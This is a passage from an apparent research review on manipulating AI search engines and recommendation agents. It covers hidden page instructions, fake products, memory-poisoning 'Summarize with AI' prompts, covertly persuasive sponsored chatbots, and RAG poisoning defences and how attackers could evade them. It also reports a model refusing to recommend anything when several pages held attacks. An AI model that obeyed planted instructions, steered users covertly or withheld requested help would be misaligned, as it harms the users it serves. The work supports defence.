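In a more realistic test, where about one listing in ten was an attack, the average F1 score fell to 81.2% and 29.2% of the alarms were false. These averages imply that in a batch of 1,000 listings with 100 attacks, the detector would catch about 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 39 of the 900 clean listings. Yin and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to the change in proportions. That explains most of the increase, but only about 20% of the alarms would have been false if the error rate had stayed the same as in the balanced test. The detector therefore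 seems to make somewhat more mistakes on the listings that a search returns.

False alarms would be a bigger problem where attacks are rarer. If one listing in 100 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, more than 80% of the alarms would be false, and an operator that removed every flagged listing would mostly remove listings from honest sellers.

The detector's task was also easier than it would be in use. It was trained on examples of every attack method, and none of the attackers knew about the detector. Each version of CORE followed a single worked example, so its texts share a recognisable layout, and the detector may have learned that layout rather than anything essential to the attack. A seller could have CORE use a different layout, or add the detector's output to the feedback that CORE already uses to revise its text.

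## Whether manipulated recommendations still serve the user

Most of the studies so far counted an attack as successful when the attacker's product appeared in the answer, which shows little about how well the answer served the user. Caville and colleagues mostly promoted real businesses that Claude had left out of its list, while Luo and Chen promoted brands that don't exist, but each recommendation of either kind counted equally as a success.

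To measure the effect on users, an experimenter can compare the answer from manipulated sources with the answer from clean ones and judge both by the user's own criteria. For a purchase, these are usually fit, price, quality and the truth of what the answer says. If u is the value to the user of acting on an answer, then

$$\text{loss}=u(\text{clean answer})-u(\text{manipulated answer})$$

Models vary from run to run, so u should be an average over many answers of each kind.

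In a hypothetical example, a shopper wants noise-cancelling headphones under $200 for long flights. Without an attack, the model recommends a pair that costs $180 and is worth $220 to the shopper, a net benefit of $40. Each attack in the table replaces that recommendation with another, which the shopper follows.

| What the attack promotes | Price | Worth to the shopper | Net benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
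| A similar pair | $185 | $220 | $35 | $5 |
| A pair without noise cancelling | $180 | $60 | −$120 | $160 |
| A pair that doesn't exist, from a fake shop | $180 | $0 | −$180 | $220 |
| A better pair that the engine had overlooked | $150 | $220 | $70 | −$30 |

All four are complete successes for the attacker, but the last one leaves the shopper better off. The average loss per question is the success rate times the loss. Promoting the similar pair therefore costs shoppers $2.50 per question at a 50% success rate, while the fake shop costs them $11 at a success rate of only 5%. The comparison also includes harm that occurs when no attack succeeds, such as SearchGEO's silent shifts and Claude's rejection of genuine software.

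Researchers rarely know what a product is worth to a particular person. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of the user's benefit. Most experiments use a substitute for that benefit, such as the extra price a model accepts or whether it misses a clearly better option.

### What shopping agents will pay for

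Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured sellers' influence in money. They showed a model two products matched on price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one description and asked which product it would recommend. They then raised the price of that product until the model chose it only half the time. Each product appeared first equally often. These are some of the results for headphones with GPT-4o:

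| Sentence added | Chosen at equal price | Extra price accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral statement | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left | 95% | 1.6% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (the rival's said one in ten return it) | 72% | 22.3% |

When prices are equal, the best-seller claim and the neutral statement appear equally strong, but the model accepted about six times as much extra cost for the best-seller claim, or about $17 on a $130 pair. If the claim is false, the shopper pays the $17 for nothing. If it is true, popularity may be useful information and may justify part of the premium. In the last row, both sentences state the same fact, so a difference in information cannot justify the premium.

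The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Each category had only six product pairs, and rewording the task changed some of the larger premiums by up to eight points. Models also differed widely. Claude Sonnet accepted a price only 1.8% higher for the best-seller claim, partly because it reacted strongly to any price difference.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested larger choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Their agents saw a mock shop page with eight products and bought one. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels to separate the effect of each. The table shows how these changes would affect a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

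| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label | With a rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 16.0% |

Position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17% for Gemini. Positions were random and gave no information about the products, so a shopper who pays more because of position gets nothing in return. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

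A seller usually can't choose its product's position or award it an "Overall Pick" label, but it can rewrite the description. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description at a time, using rivals' sales shares and without inventing features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, while the most successful one, for a phone case, gained 23.6 points. The experiment doesn't show whether shoppers were better off, since a clearer description can also help an agent find the right product.

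Agents also make poor choices without any manipulation. When one listing was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 15.1%. The recommendation an agent makes without an attack is therefore only a baseline, and an attack could occasionally lead to a better one. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which ran similar consumer-choice experiments, also concludes that superficial cues easily sway agents.

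### When several sellers attack

Allouah and colleagues let only one seller at a time rewrite its description. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied what happens when competitors also manipulate their pages. They tested two live search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, on 50 web pages they had built about fictional cameras, books and news. Some pages contained hidden instructions to recommend only that page's product. The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers asked the engines to search their website by name. The main results therefore describe what happens after retrieval.

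In the first test, Bing always recommended both of two comparable cameras. After the attacker added hidden text to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the whole advantage came from recommending the other camera less often, which left the user with fewer options.

Nestaas and colleagues then tested their fictional cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Without an attack, Bing recommended a fictional camera 34.0% of the time. Hidden text raised this to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras. This result is much worse for users than the first, because nobody can buy the recommended camera.

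The hidden text could also be on a page other than the product's own. Text on one news page could make Bing cite only a different outlet, although this worked at most 25% of the time. When it worked, 80% of Bing's answers didn't mention the page with the text, so a user would have had trouble tracing the cause.

One test did use an ordinary search. Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Perplexity's default model repeated the claim in all eight trials in which it read the page. They also found that Bing Copilot often reads beyond the first page of results. In half of a sample of popular searches, it used at least one page ranked below tenth on Bing's search interface.

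In one experiment, each engine chose among four products, and the number of product pages containing an attack varied. A seller gained by attacking whatever the others did, but as more sellers attacked, all of them were recommended less often than when nobody attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks. Refusing protects the user from a bad product but also denies them the help they asked for.

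The same pattern appeared with plugins, add-ons that a model chooses from their descriptions. An attack made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose the promoted plugin as a comparable competitor, but when attacks competed, the model made fewer selections in total. Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and the engines and models have since changed.

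*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests honest edits, a milder form of competition. It contains more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, split between product recommendations and question answering. Puerto and colleagues made pages more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, added statistics or quotations, or put a summary at the top. They then measured how much earlier GPT-4o-mini cited the edited page.

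Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain. The best of them, adding a summary to a retail listing, moved its citation up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting an unedited listing first in the model's input moved its citation up by 2.77 places. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of the edits helped significantly, and all of them made retail listings do slightly worse on average.

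When Puerto and colleagues increased the number of sellers using the best methods from one to all ten, the average gain per seller fell toward zero. Much of this drop is arithmetic. If a model ranks the same ten products before and after the edits, a product can rise only if others fall, so the ten changes in rank add up to zero even if every edit made its page more useful. The benchmark therefore shows that sellers can't all gain, but not that shoppers lose. Shoppers do lose when competing attacks make a model withhold its advice.

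### When restraint can last

Sellers compete for the same customers again and again, so the threat of retaliation might discourage attacks. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, modelled two sellers of interchangeable products who share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. A lone successful attacker takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to β, because users trust the engine less. Each seller's average payoffs are

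$$R=\tfrac12,\quad T=\tfrac{1+p}{2}-c,\quad S=\tfrac{1-p}{2},\quad Q=\tfrac12-\tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2}-c$$

R is the payoff when neither attacks, T when only this seller attacks, S when only the rival does and Q when both do. In the basic model, both sellers attack forever after the first attack. Let δ be the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Restraint is then worth R/(1−δ) in total, and attacking is worth T + δQ/(1−δ). Restraint pays at least as well if

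$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-Q}=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

With invented values of 0.05 for c and 0.4 for β, the formula gives these results:

| Attack success (p) | T | Q | Lowest δ at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.207 | 0.577 |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.615 |
| 20% | 0.550 | 0.438 | 0.446 |

A seller with a δ of 0.6 would hold back when attacks succeed 90% of the time but would attack when they succeed 50% of the time. Partly reducing the success rate can therefore encourage attacks, because it reduces the damage from permanent retaliation more than the gain from a first attack. If the rate is cut further, to 20%, the seller holds back again.

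A limit on attack success may also have no effect. If the seller in this example could choose the strength of its attack, its most profitable success rate would be about 56%, so a defence that capped the rate at 70% would change nothing. Raising the cost of an attack is more dependable because it always lowers the δ needed for restraint.

These results depend on sellers knowing when a rival has attacked. Real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, and Hu expects this to make restraint harder. Hu also assumes that the products are interchangeable, which matters even more for users. Under this assumption, a lone attack does not harm the buyer, and the model includes harm to users only through β. The model helps explain why sellers might start or stop attacking, but it does not measure how much an unsuitable recommendation harms the person who follows it.

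### Preferences planted in an assistant's memory

A manipulated page can influence an answer only if the assistant retrieves it for that question. Some companies try to avoid this limit by changing the assistant's memory, the store of facts and preferences it keeps between conversations. Microsoft (2026) described the practice in February and named it AI recommendation poisoning.

The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may treat the company's request as the user's own preference. The instruction arrives in the user's message, so the assistant has less reason to distrust it than text found on a web page.

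Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. Ready-made tools let website owners add such buttons easily.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft didn't publish a success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its researchers could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Microsoft's examples of the consequences, such as a business owner who loses everything on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

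A planted preference can affect many later answers, so it may harm the user much more than one bad recommendation would. To measure that harm, a researcher would have to ask the assistant the same questions with and without the saved preference. Consent also matters, because a user who deliberately tells an assistant to favour a certain shop gets what they wanted, while someone who clicked a button for a summary did not ask for the preference. Microsoft compares the practice to adware for this reason.

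### Whether users check or notice

Users could limit the damage by checking the sources, but few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. The data are observational, so the overviews may not have caused all of the difference, but it remained after the researchers accounted for the type of query and each person's habits.

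Rates of checking references were higher in a user study of chatbots in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), but still below 25% on every system. People checked references most with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate. Design may help a little, since *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the answer, for example under a dropdown button.

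Clicking through to a cited source also has limited value against planted claims. It lets the user see whether the model misquoted the source, but a fake review that was quoted accurately will match the answer. The user would need independent evidence, which they hoped the engine would find for them.

People are no better at noticing when the assistant itself pushes a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which one book in five was randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

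| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone didn't significantly change how many people chose a sponsored book. Adding the warning and labels to the persuasive chatbot didn't either, although it roughly doubled the detection score. In the conversations that ended with a sponsored choice, the models had often played down the alternatives with caveats or brief, flat descriptions. A user who sees only one enthusiastic description has little reason to suspect that the model treated the other books differently.

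Salvi and colleagues also came closer than most to measuring the user's benefit. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The differences between conditions weren't significant, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that people valued the books they had been steered towards. The result could also reflect how the sponsored books were chosen. The chatbot's sponsored books were picked at random from those that matched the reader's request, so many were probably about as suitable as the alternatives, like the first pair of headphones in the example. A real advertiser might promote something much less suitable. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points when they learned about the persuasion.

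### The provider's own interests

The persuasion in this experiment came from the chatbot's operator, whose access and incentives differ from those of an outside attacker. A seller has to get its page retrieved and then influence a model it doesn't control, whereas an operator can instruct the model directly. An operator also has a commercial reason to stop outsiders from manipulating its chatbot's answers, but it may profit from steering them itself.

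*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. It notes that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that fits the user less well, and that suspicion of commercial influence may weaken trust in the answers. The risk of losing trust gives the provider some reason for restraint, but the low detection scores in the book experiment suggest users may not notice enough to withdraw their trust.

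The user-interest test applies to both cases, because an unsuitable pair of headphones serves the shopper equally badly whether a seller or the provider promoted it. The remedies differ because filtering web pages does not remove an operator's instruction. The user's own request may help. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when those products were harmful. This remedy also requires users to suspect a problem beforehand.

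### Where honest optimisation ends

Researchers disagree about which forms of optimisation are deceptive. Puerto and colleagues treat their methods as ethical because owners edit only their own documents. That can't be enough, since most of the hidden instructions in Nestaas and colleagues' experiments were also on the attacker's own pages. Even supposedly honest methods carry some risk, because a language model told to add statistics or quotations to a page may invent them.

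Buecheler and colleagues use truthfulness to separate acceptable from unacceptable manipulation. They assumed that every sentence they tested was true of the product, but they acknowledge that a claim can be plausible without having been verified, and that a live system would need some way to check. This standard rules out fake reviews and invented brands but permits the "nine in ten buyers keep it" sentence, which was worth more to the seller than the best-seller claim and gave the shopper no more information than the rival's sentence did.

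Nestaas and colleagues doubt that there is a clear boundary between manipulation and legitimate optimisation. If many people search for the best and cheapest smartphone, a language model is likely to rank a shop highly if it describes its phones in those words. Traditional search optimisation also encourages pages to match what people search for, and "best" is often a matter of opinion. An engine that penalised such wording would have to determine whether each claim was true.

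It is useful to judge the method behind a recommendation separately from its effect on the user. Hidden commands, invented evidence and unrequested memory entries are deceptive even when the shopper ends up with good headphones, while an accurate specification sheet is honest even if it leads someone to buy the wrong pair. Cases are harder to judge when a seller selects or words true claims to exploit a model's tendencies. In those cases, a comparison of what users get with and without the wording would be better evidence of harm than the seller's success rate.

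## Defences at the retrieval and generation stages

An operator can try to keep a manipulated page out of the search results, remove it before the generator reads it, or limit its effect on the answer. Each defence depends on some difference between manipulated and honest pages, such as odd wording or claims that contradict the other pages, so an attack that avoids that difference gets past the defence.

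A filter that removes planted documents may also remove useful ones, so researchers measure clean accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it. Stopping existing attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than stopping an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around a defence by someone who knows how it works. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against adaptive attacks, and they singled out RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions.

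### Splitting and masking documents

Many retrieval-stage attacks add text to a page so that the page matches queries it otherwise wouldn't. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to cancel the effect of the added text.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and computes an embedding for each one. It then averages the embeddings of every group of fragments of a given size. With five fragments in groups of three, each document gets ten averaged embeddings. The system runs ten searches and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. The method assumes that a fragment of a legitimate document has an embedding similar to that of the whole document. Text planted in one fragment contributes only a third of any average that includes it.

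Suppose a group's average misleads the retriever only if it includes at least two altered fragments. If the attacker has altered two of the five fragments, three of the ten groups include both, and the other seven outvote them. If the attacker has altered three, seven groups include at least two of them and the protection fails. An attacker who writes the whole page can alter all five.

RAGMask runs after an initial search that returns more documents than the system needs. It hides a few tokens at a time in each document and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes them. It then reranks the documents using the remaining text.

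Pathmanathan and colleagues altered irrelevant documents so that four retrievers would return them. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, averaged over the four retrievers. The first three rows show how often the retriever returned an altered document, and the last shows how often it found a correct one without an attack.

| Test | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| String computed with HotFlip | 44.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
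| Copy of the query | 70.5% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Query blended in by paraphrasing | 80.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| No attack, correct document found | 74.0% | 49.3% | 60.8% |

RAGPart and RAGMask stopped nearly all the attacks, but in ordinary retrieval RAGPart lost a third of the successful searches and RAGMask almost a fifth. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, which is hard to accept. The RAGMask figures also come from different settings, since it hid one token at a time in the clean test and ten at a time under attack.

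Better settings may reduce the loss in ordinary retrieval success. In a tuning test on financial questions, RAGMask hid 25 tokens at a time and used a less sensitive threshold for deletion. Ordinary retrieval success fell from 74% to 71%, while the paraphrasing attack's success fell from 95% to 9%. An operator would have to find such settings without knowing which attack to expect.

None of the attacks in the main test targeted the defences. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker would need unusually long embeddings to dominate RAGPart's averages, and that these would be hard to produce and easy to detect. The claim that they are hard to produce is doubtful for Contriever, because Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas produced attack passages for it with embeddings about five times the normal length. The operator might therefore also need a filter on embedding length.

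Neither method can stop a false document that is about the subject of the query. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain. It matches a question about Everest's location as well as a correct document does, so there is no added text to cancel. A fake review of headphones is likewise relevant to a search for headphone reviews.

### Fluency filters and search spam rules

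Perplexity filters, which remove improbably worded text, work against some computed strings. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 143 for unaltered documents and 989 for those with HotFlip strings aimed at Contriever. But documents with a copied query averaged only 119, and those with a paraphrased query averaged 74. A filter strict enough to catch these would remove the unaltered documents first. Having a language model paraphrase every document before retrieval also disrupted computed strings but not fluent attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif had already shown that GASLITE could evade perplexity filters with more natural wording.

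Search companies can use information beyond a page's wording, and they can penalise a site after discovering abuse. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified in its *Latest documentation updates* that its spam policies also apply to generative AI responses in Google Search. The definition of spam on its policy page now includes attempts to manipulate those responses.

Google's rules prohibit several of the methods described earlier, including text hidden from human visitors, large numbers of pages that add nothing for users, and content copied from other sites without added value. They also prohibit automated queries to Google without permission, which would include the repeated testing an attacker needs to refine a page against Google's answers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google enforces the rules partly with SpamBrain, an AI system it updates from time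 to time. Since April 2026, it has also been able to use reports from the public as grounds for a manual penalty.

These rules mostly describe methods of promotion, and a false claim need not use any of them. Someone who posts one invented review on a forum has hidden nothing and produced nothing in bulk. Google's general ban on deceiving users is broad enough to cover the review, but Google would first have to discover that it was false. In July 2026 Google added a guideline on fake and undisclosed incentivised reviews, but only to its instructions for review snippets, the ratings that search results can show for a website's pages.

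Another rule restricts third-party pages that exploit a host site's established ranking. Google says the rule allows forums, comment sections and press-release services, and engines often cite sites with open posting. Penalties don't affect results shown in the European Economic Area, where Google may instead rank the pages separately from the rest of the site. The documentation gives no figures for how often any of these policies keep manipulated pages out of AI answers.

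### Looking for suspicious resemblance

Once the system has a short list of documents, it can compare them with one another. When attackers generate several texts for the same question, as in PoisonedRAG, the texts tend to resemble each other closely. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, treat this resemblance as a sign of attack.

TrustRAG first uses k-means to sort the retrieved documents into two groups by embedding, and it discards documents that are too similar. It also checks for shared wording, which helps it keep a group that contains one planted text among legitimate ones. In the second stage, the generator writes out information about the question from its training and compares it with the remaining documents. It removes conflicting or irrelevant material, then selects either its own information or the documents as the basis for its answer.

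The table shows how often PoisonedRAG still produced the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. A poison rate of 20% means one planted text.

| Poison rate | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against a single planted text because there are no other planted texts to group it with, so the defence then depends mostly on the second stage. That stage relies heavily on what the model learned in training. At a poison rate of 100%, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, presumably because the model had already learned the answers.

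A model's memory helps much less with recent or obscure subjects. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of an attack that disguises planted documents, also tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. A shopper who asks about headphones released last week could therefore lose most of the useful pages.

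Zhou and colleagues also tested a harder attack, in which the planted texts varied in meaning, reasoning and style. It succeeded 1% to 9% of the time with a different generator, Mistral-Nemo-12B. The published rates are for both stages together, so it is unclear whether the varied texts were filtered out by clustering or by checking them against the model's internal knowledge. The questions also had established answers, unlike questions about a new or invented product. TrustRAG took about twice as long as an ordinary system.

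*SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes documents that cluster too tightly, on the assumption that planted texts share phrasing or a template. A seller can make this assumption less reliable by using different writers or by asking a language model for different kinds of page. The false-consensus sources in SearchGEO already varied in much this way.

### Looking for the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats documents that agree as trustworthy and tries to remove those that contradict them. The generator first answers the question from each document separately, and the system discards answers of "I don't know". A second model then estimates whether each pair of remaining answers is contradictory, and the system selects the largest set of documents with no contradictions. The generator writes the final answer from all the documents in that set.

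Search rank breaks ties between equally large sets of consistent documents. In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, as are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5. It would still choose four consistent documents at the bottom of the list over three at the top.

For longer lists, a second version draws small samples of documents, favouring those with higher ranks, and compares the answers from the samples. This avoids checking every possible set, which would mean about a million sets for 20 documents.

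The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved passages, one of which contained the attack's instruction. A judge model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task and system | No attack | Attack in first passage | Attack in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
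| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The defence barely reduced clean performance here, far less than RAGPart did or than TrustRAG did on unfamiliar subjects. It also recovered most of the performance lost to the attack, even when the attacker controlled the top result. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

One theorem guarantees that the method selects exactly the honest documents if the contradiction model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are malicious. A second theorem allows for mistakes. If attackers control up to a fifth of the documents, the chance of selecting a malicious one becomes very small as the list gets longer.

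The conditions of the second theorem are demanding. The chance that the model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest documents must be less than 1/(2m), where m is the number of honest documents. With ten documents, two of them malicious, the limit is 6.25%, and it becomes stricter as the list gets longer. The contradiction model that Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures do not measure the error rate in the theorem, but they give little reason to assume that the condition holds for long lists of real web pages.

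### When the attacker supplies the agreement

Both guarantees also assume that honest answers agree and malicious ones contradict them. Shen and colleagues argue that this assumption holds for product promotion, because a planted page would recommend a product that the other pages do not. But honest pages also often differ in which products they recommend.

Suppose seven honest pages each recommend a different pair of headphones, and three planted pages all recommend the same invented pair. If the contradiction model classifies different recommendations as contradictory, each honest page is consistent only with itself. The three planted pages then form the largest consistent set, and the system discards every honest page. If the model classifies them as compatible, because more than one pair can be good, the system discards nothing and the generator receives all ten pages, including the three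 planted ones.

The restaurant pages in FORGE were similarly divided, and the planted ones also held the top three ranks, so a tie-break by rank would have favoured the attacker. A defence that relies on a majority is more reliable for a question like who runs OpenAI, where most genuine pages give the same answer and one or two planted pages stand out.

### Reading each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an earlier attempt to limit the influence of a few corrupted passages. The generator answers from each passage separately, and the system combines the answers. A malicious passage can change the answer drawn from it, but it can't affect the answers drawn from the others.

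The simplest version is a vote. Suppose the system reads ten passages, of which seven support answer A, one supports answer B and two give no answer. An attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support A with passages that support B. With two replacements, the vote is 5 to 3 and A still wins. With three, it is 4 to 4 and A is no longer certain to win. In general, if a passages support A, b support B and the attacker corrupts c of them, A is certain to win when

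$$a-c>b+c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad c<\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Here the limit is (7 − 1)/2 = 3, so the vote can tolerate two corrupted passages but not three.

The limit holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, including hidden instructions and false evidence, even if the attacker knows the method. The defences in this section that inspect wording or resemblance offer no such limit. The actual system calculates its limits differently because it combines keywords or next-token probabilities instead of counting whole answers, but the principle is the same.

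The margin is often small in practice. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the right answer. If three passages in ten support A and none supports B, the vote can tolerate only one corrupted passage. If two in five support A, it can't tolerate any. In the TrustRAG tests on Natural Questions, a single planted text succeeded against RobustRAG 27% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B. The rate rose to 83% when all the texts were poisoned, which no majority vote can defend against.

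Reading passages separately is also slow and loses information. RobustRAG made 11 model calls per question in those tests and took almost 12 times as long as an ordinary system. In the GPT-4o-mini tests by Shen and colleagues, it reduced clean accuracy on Natural Questions from 66.6% to 60.4%. The biography score fell further, from 81.0 to 61.2, because a good biography combines details from many passages and a keyword vote discards many of them. ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss by letting the generator read the selected documents together at the end.

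Recommendations have the same problem. One page may describe how well a pair of headphones blocks engine noise, while another compares battery life and a third lists the price. The right choice for a long flight may be clear only from all three pages together, without any of them recommending it.

An attacker can also get onto a list of recommendations more easily than change a single answer. Suppose a system counts how many of ten pages recommend each pair and returns the top five, which have 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 recommendations. An attacker who replaces two pages with reviews of an invented pair gives it two recommendations and displaces the fifth pair. Reaching first place would take many more pages, but the shopper's list already includes a fake product.

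### Separating documents inside the model

A model can also keep retrieved documents separate while processing them all in one input. As a language model processes each token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier tokens. Normally, a token in the fifth document can draw on anything in the first four, so a malicious document can affect how the model represents a legitimate one that follows it.

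Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block these connections. In their method, SDAG, a token at position r may draw on a token at position c only if

$$r\ge c\quad\text{and}\quad\big(c\in\text{instructions}\;\lor\; r\in\text{question or answer}\;\lor\; r,c\in\text{same document}\big)$$

The model processes each document without seeing the others, but can use all of them when it processes the question and generates the answer. This requires only a change to the attention mask, the table that determines which tokens can affect which others, and adds no extra model calls.

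Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and a collection of about 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, with planted texts in the style of PoisonedRAG. In the main tests, they placed the planted texts directly among the retrieved documents, so the attack did not depend on retrieval. SDAG substantially reduced attack success and often improved accuracy under attack. It outperformed existing defences against a single planted document, where methods that rely on similarity between planted texts have little to detect. Against several planted documents, it worked best when combined with one of those methods.

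Clean accuracy fell at first because the models had learned with ordinary attention, but a short period of further training with the new mask restored it fully. SDAG requires control of the model's attention mask, so companies that access a commercial model through its public interface cannot use it unless the provider adds it.

Dekel and colleagues also varied which planted documents the attacker chose. Attacks were more effective when the planted documents had embeddings close to those of the honest ones. This gives attackers another reason to keep the embeddings close, which also makes planted documents harder for a clustering filter to isolate. However, this variation was not a direct attempt to defeat the mask.

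SDAG lacks a guarantee like RobustRAG's because the answer can still draw on every document. A false review that is convincing by itself remains convincing when the model reads it separately, and three planted reviews that agree still agree when the model combines them in its answer.

### Detecting and tracing a poisoned answer

Other researchers look for signs of an attack while the model is answering. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these at every layer for the last token of the input, just before the model began its answer, and used them to train a classifier to distinguish when the model gave the correct answer from when planted texts made it give the attacker's answer. The classifier labels a new case by finding the most similar one in a small set of labelled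 examples.

On Natural Questions, the classifier detected between 98.2% and 99.4% of poisoned answers from five models, with false-alarm rates between 0.6% and 1.9%. It doesn't change the answers, so the only direct loss of clean accuracy comes from how the operator handles false alarms. Even these low rates could be a problem where attacks are rare. If one answer in 1,000 were poisoned and the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 1%, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

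The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the newest was Llama 3, so the results may not apply to current commercial models. In the classifier's training data, every poisoned example led to a wrong answer and every clean one to a right answer, so the classifier may partly detect a conflict between the documents and the model's memory. An invented headphone brand may cause no such conflict, because the model has no information about it. Most recommendations also have no agreed correct answer to use as a training label.

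Tracing begins after someone has reported a bad answer. Some earlier methods identify the retrieved passage that caused it, so an operator may delete a long passage because of one false sentence. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the exact words responsible.

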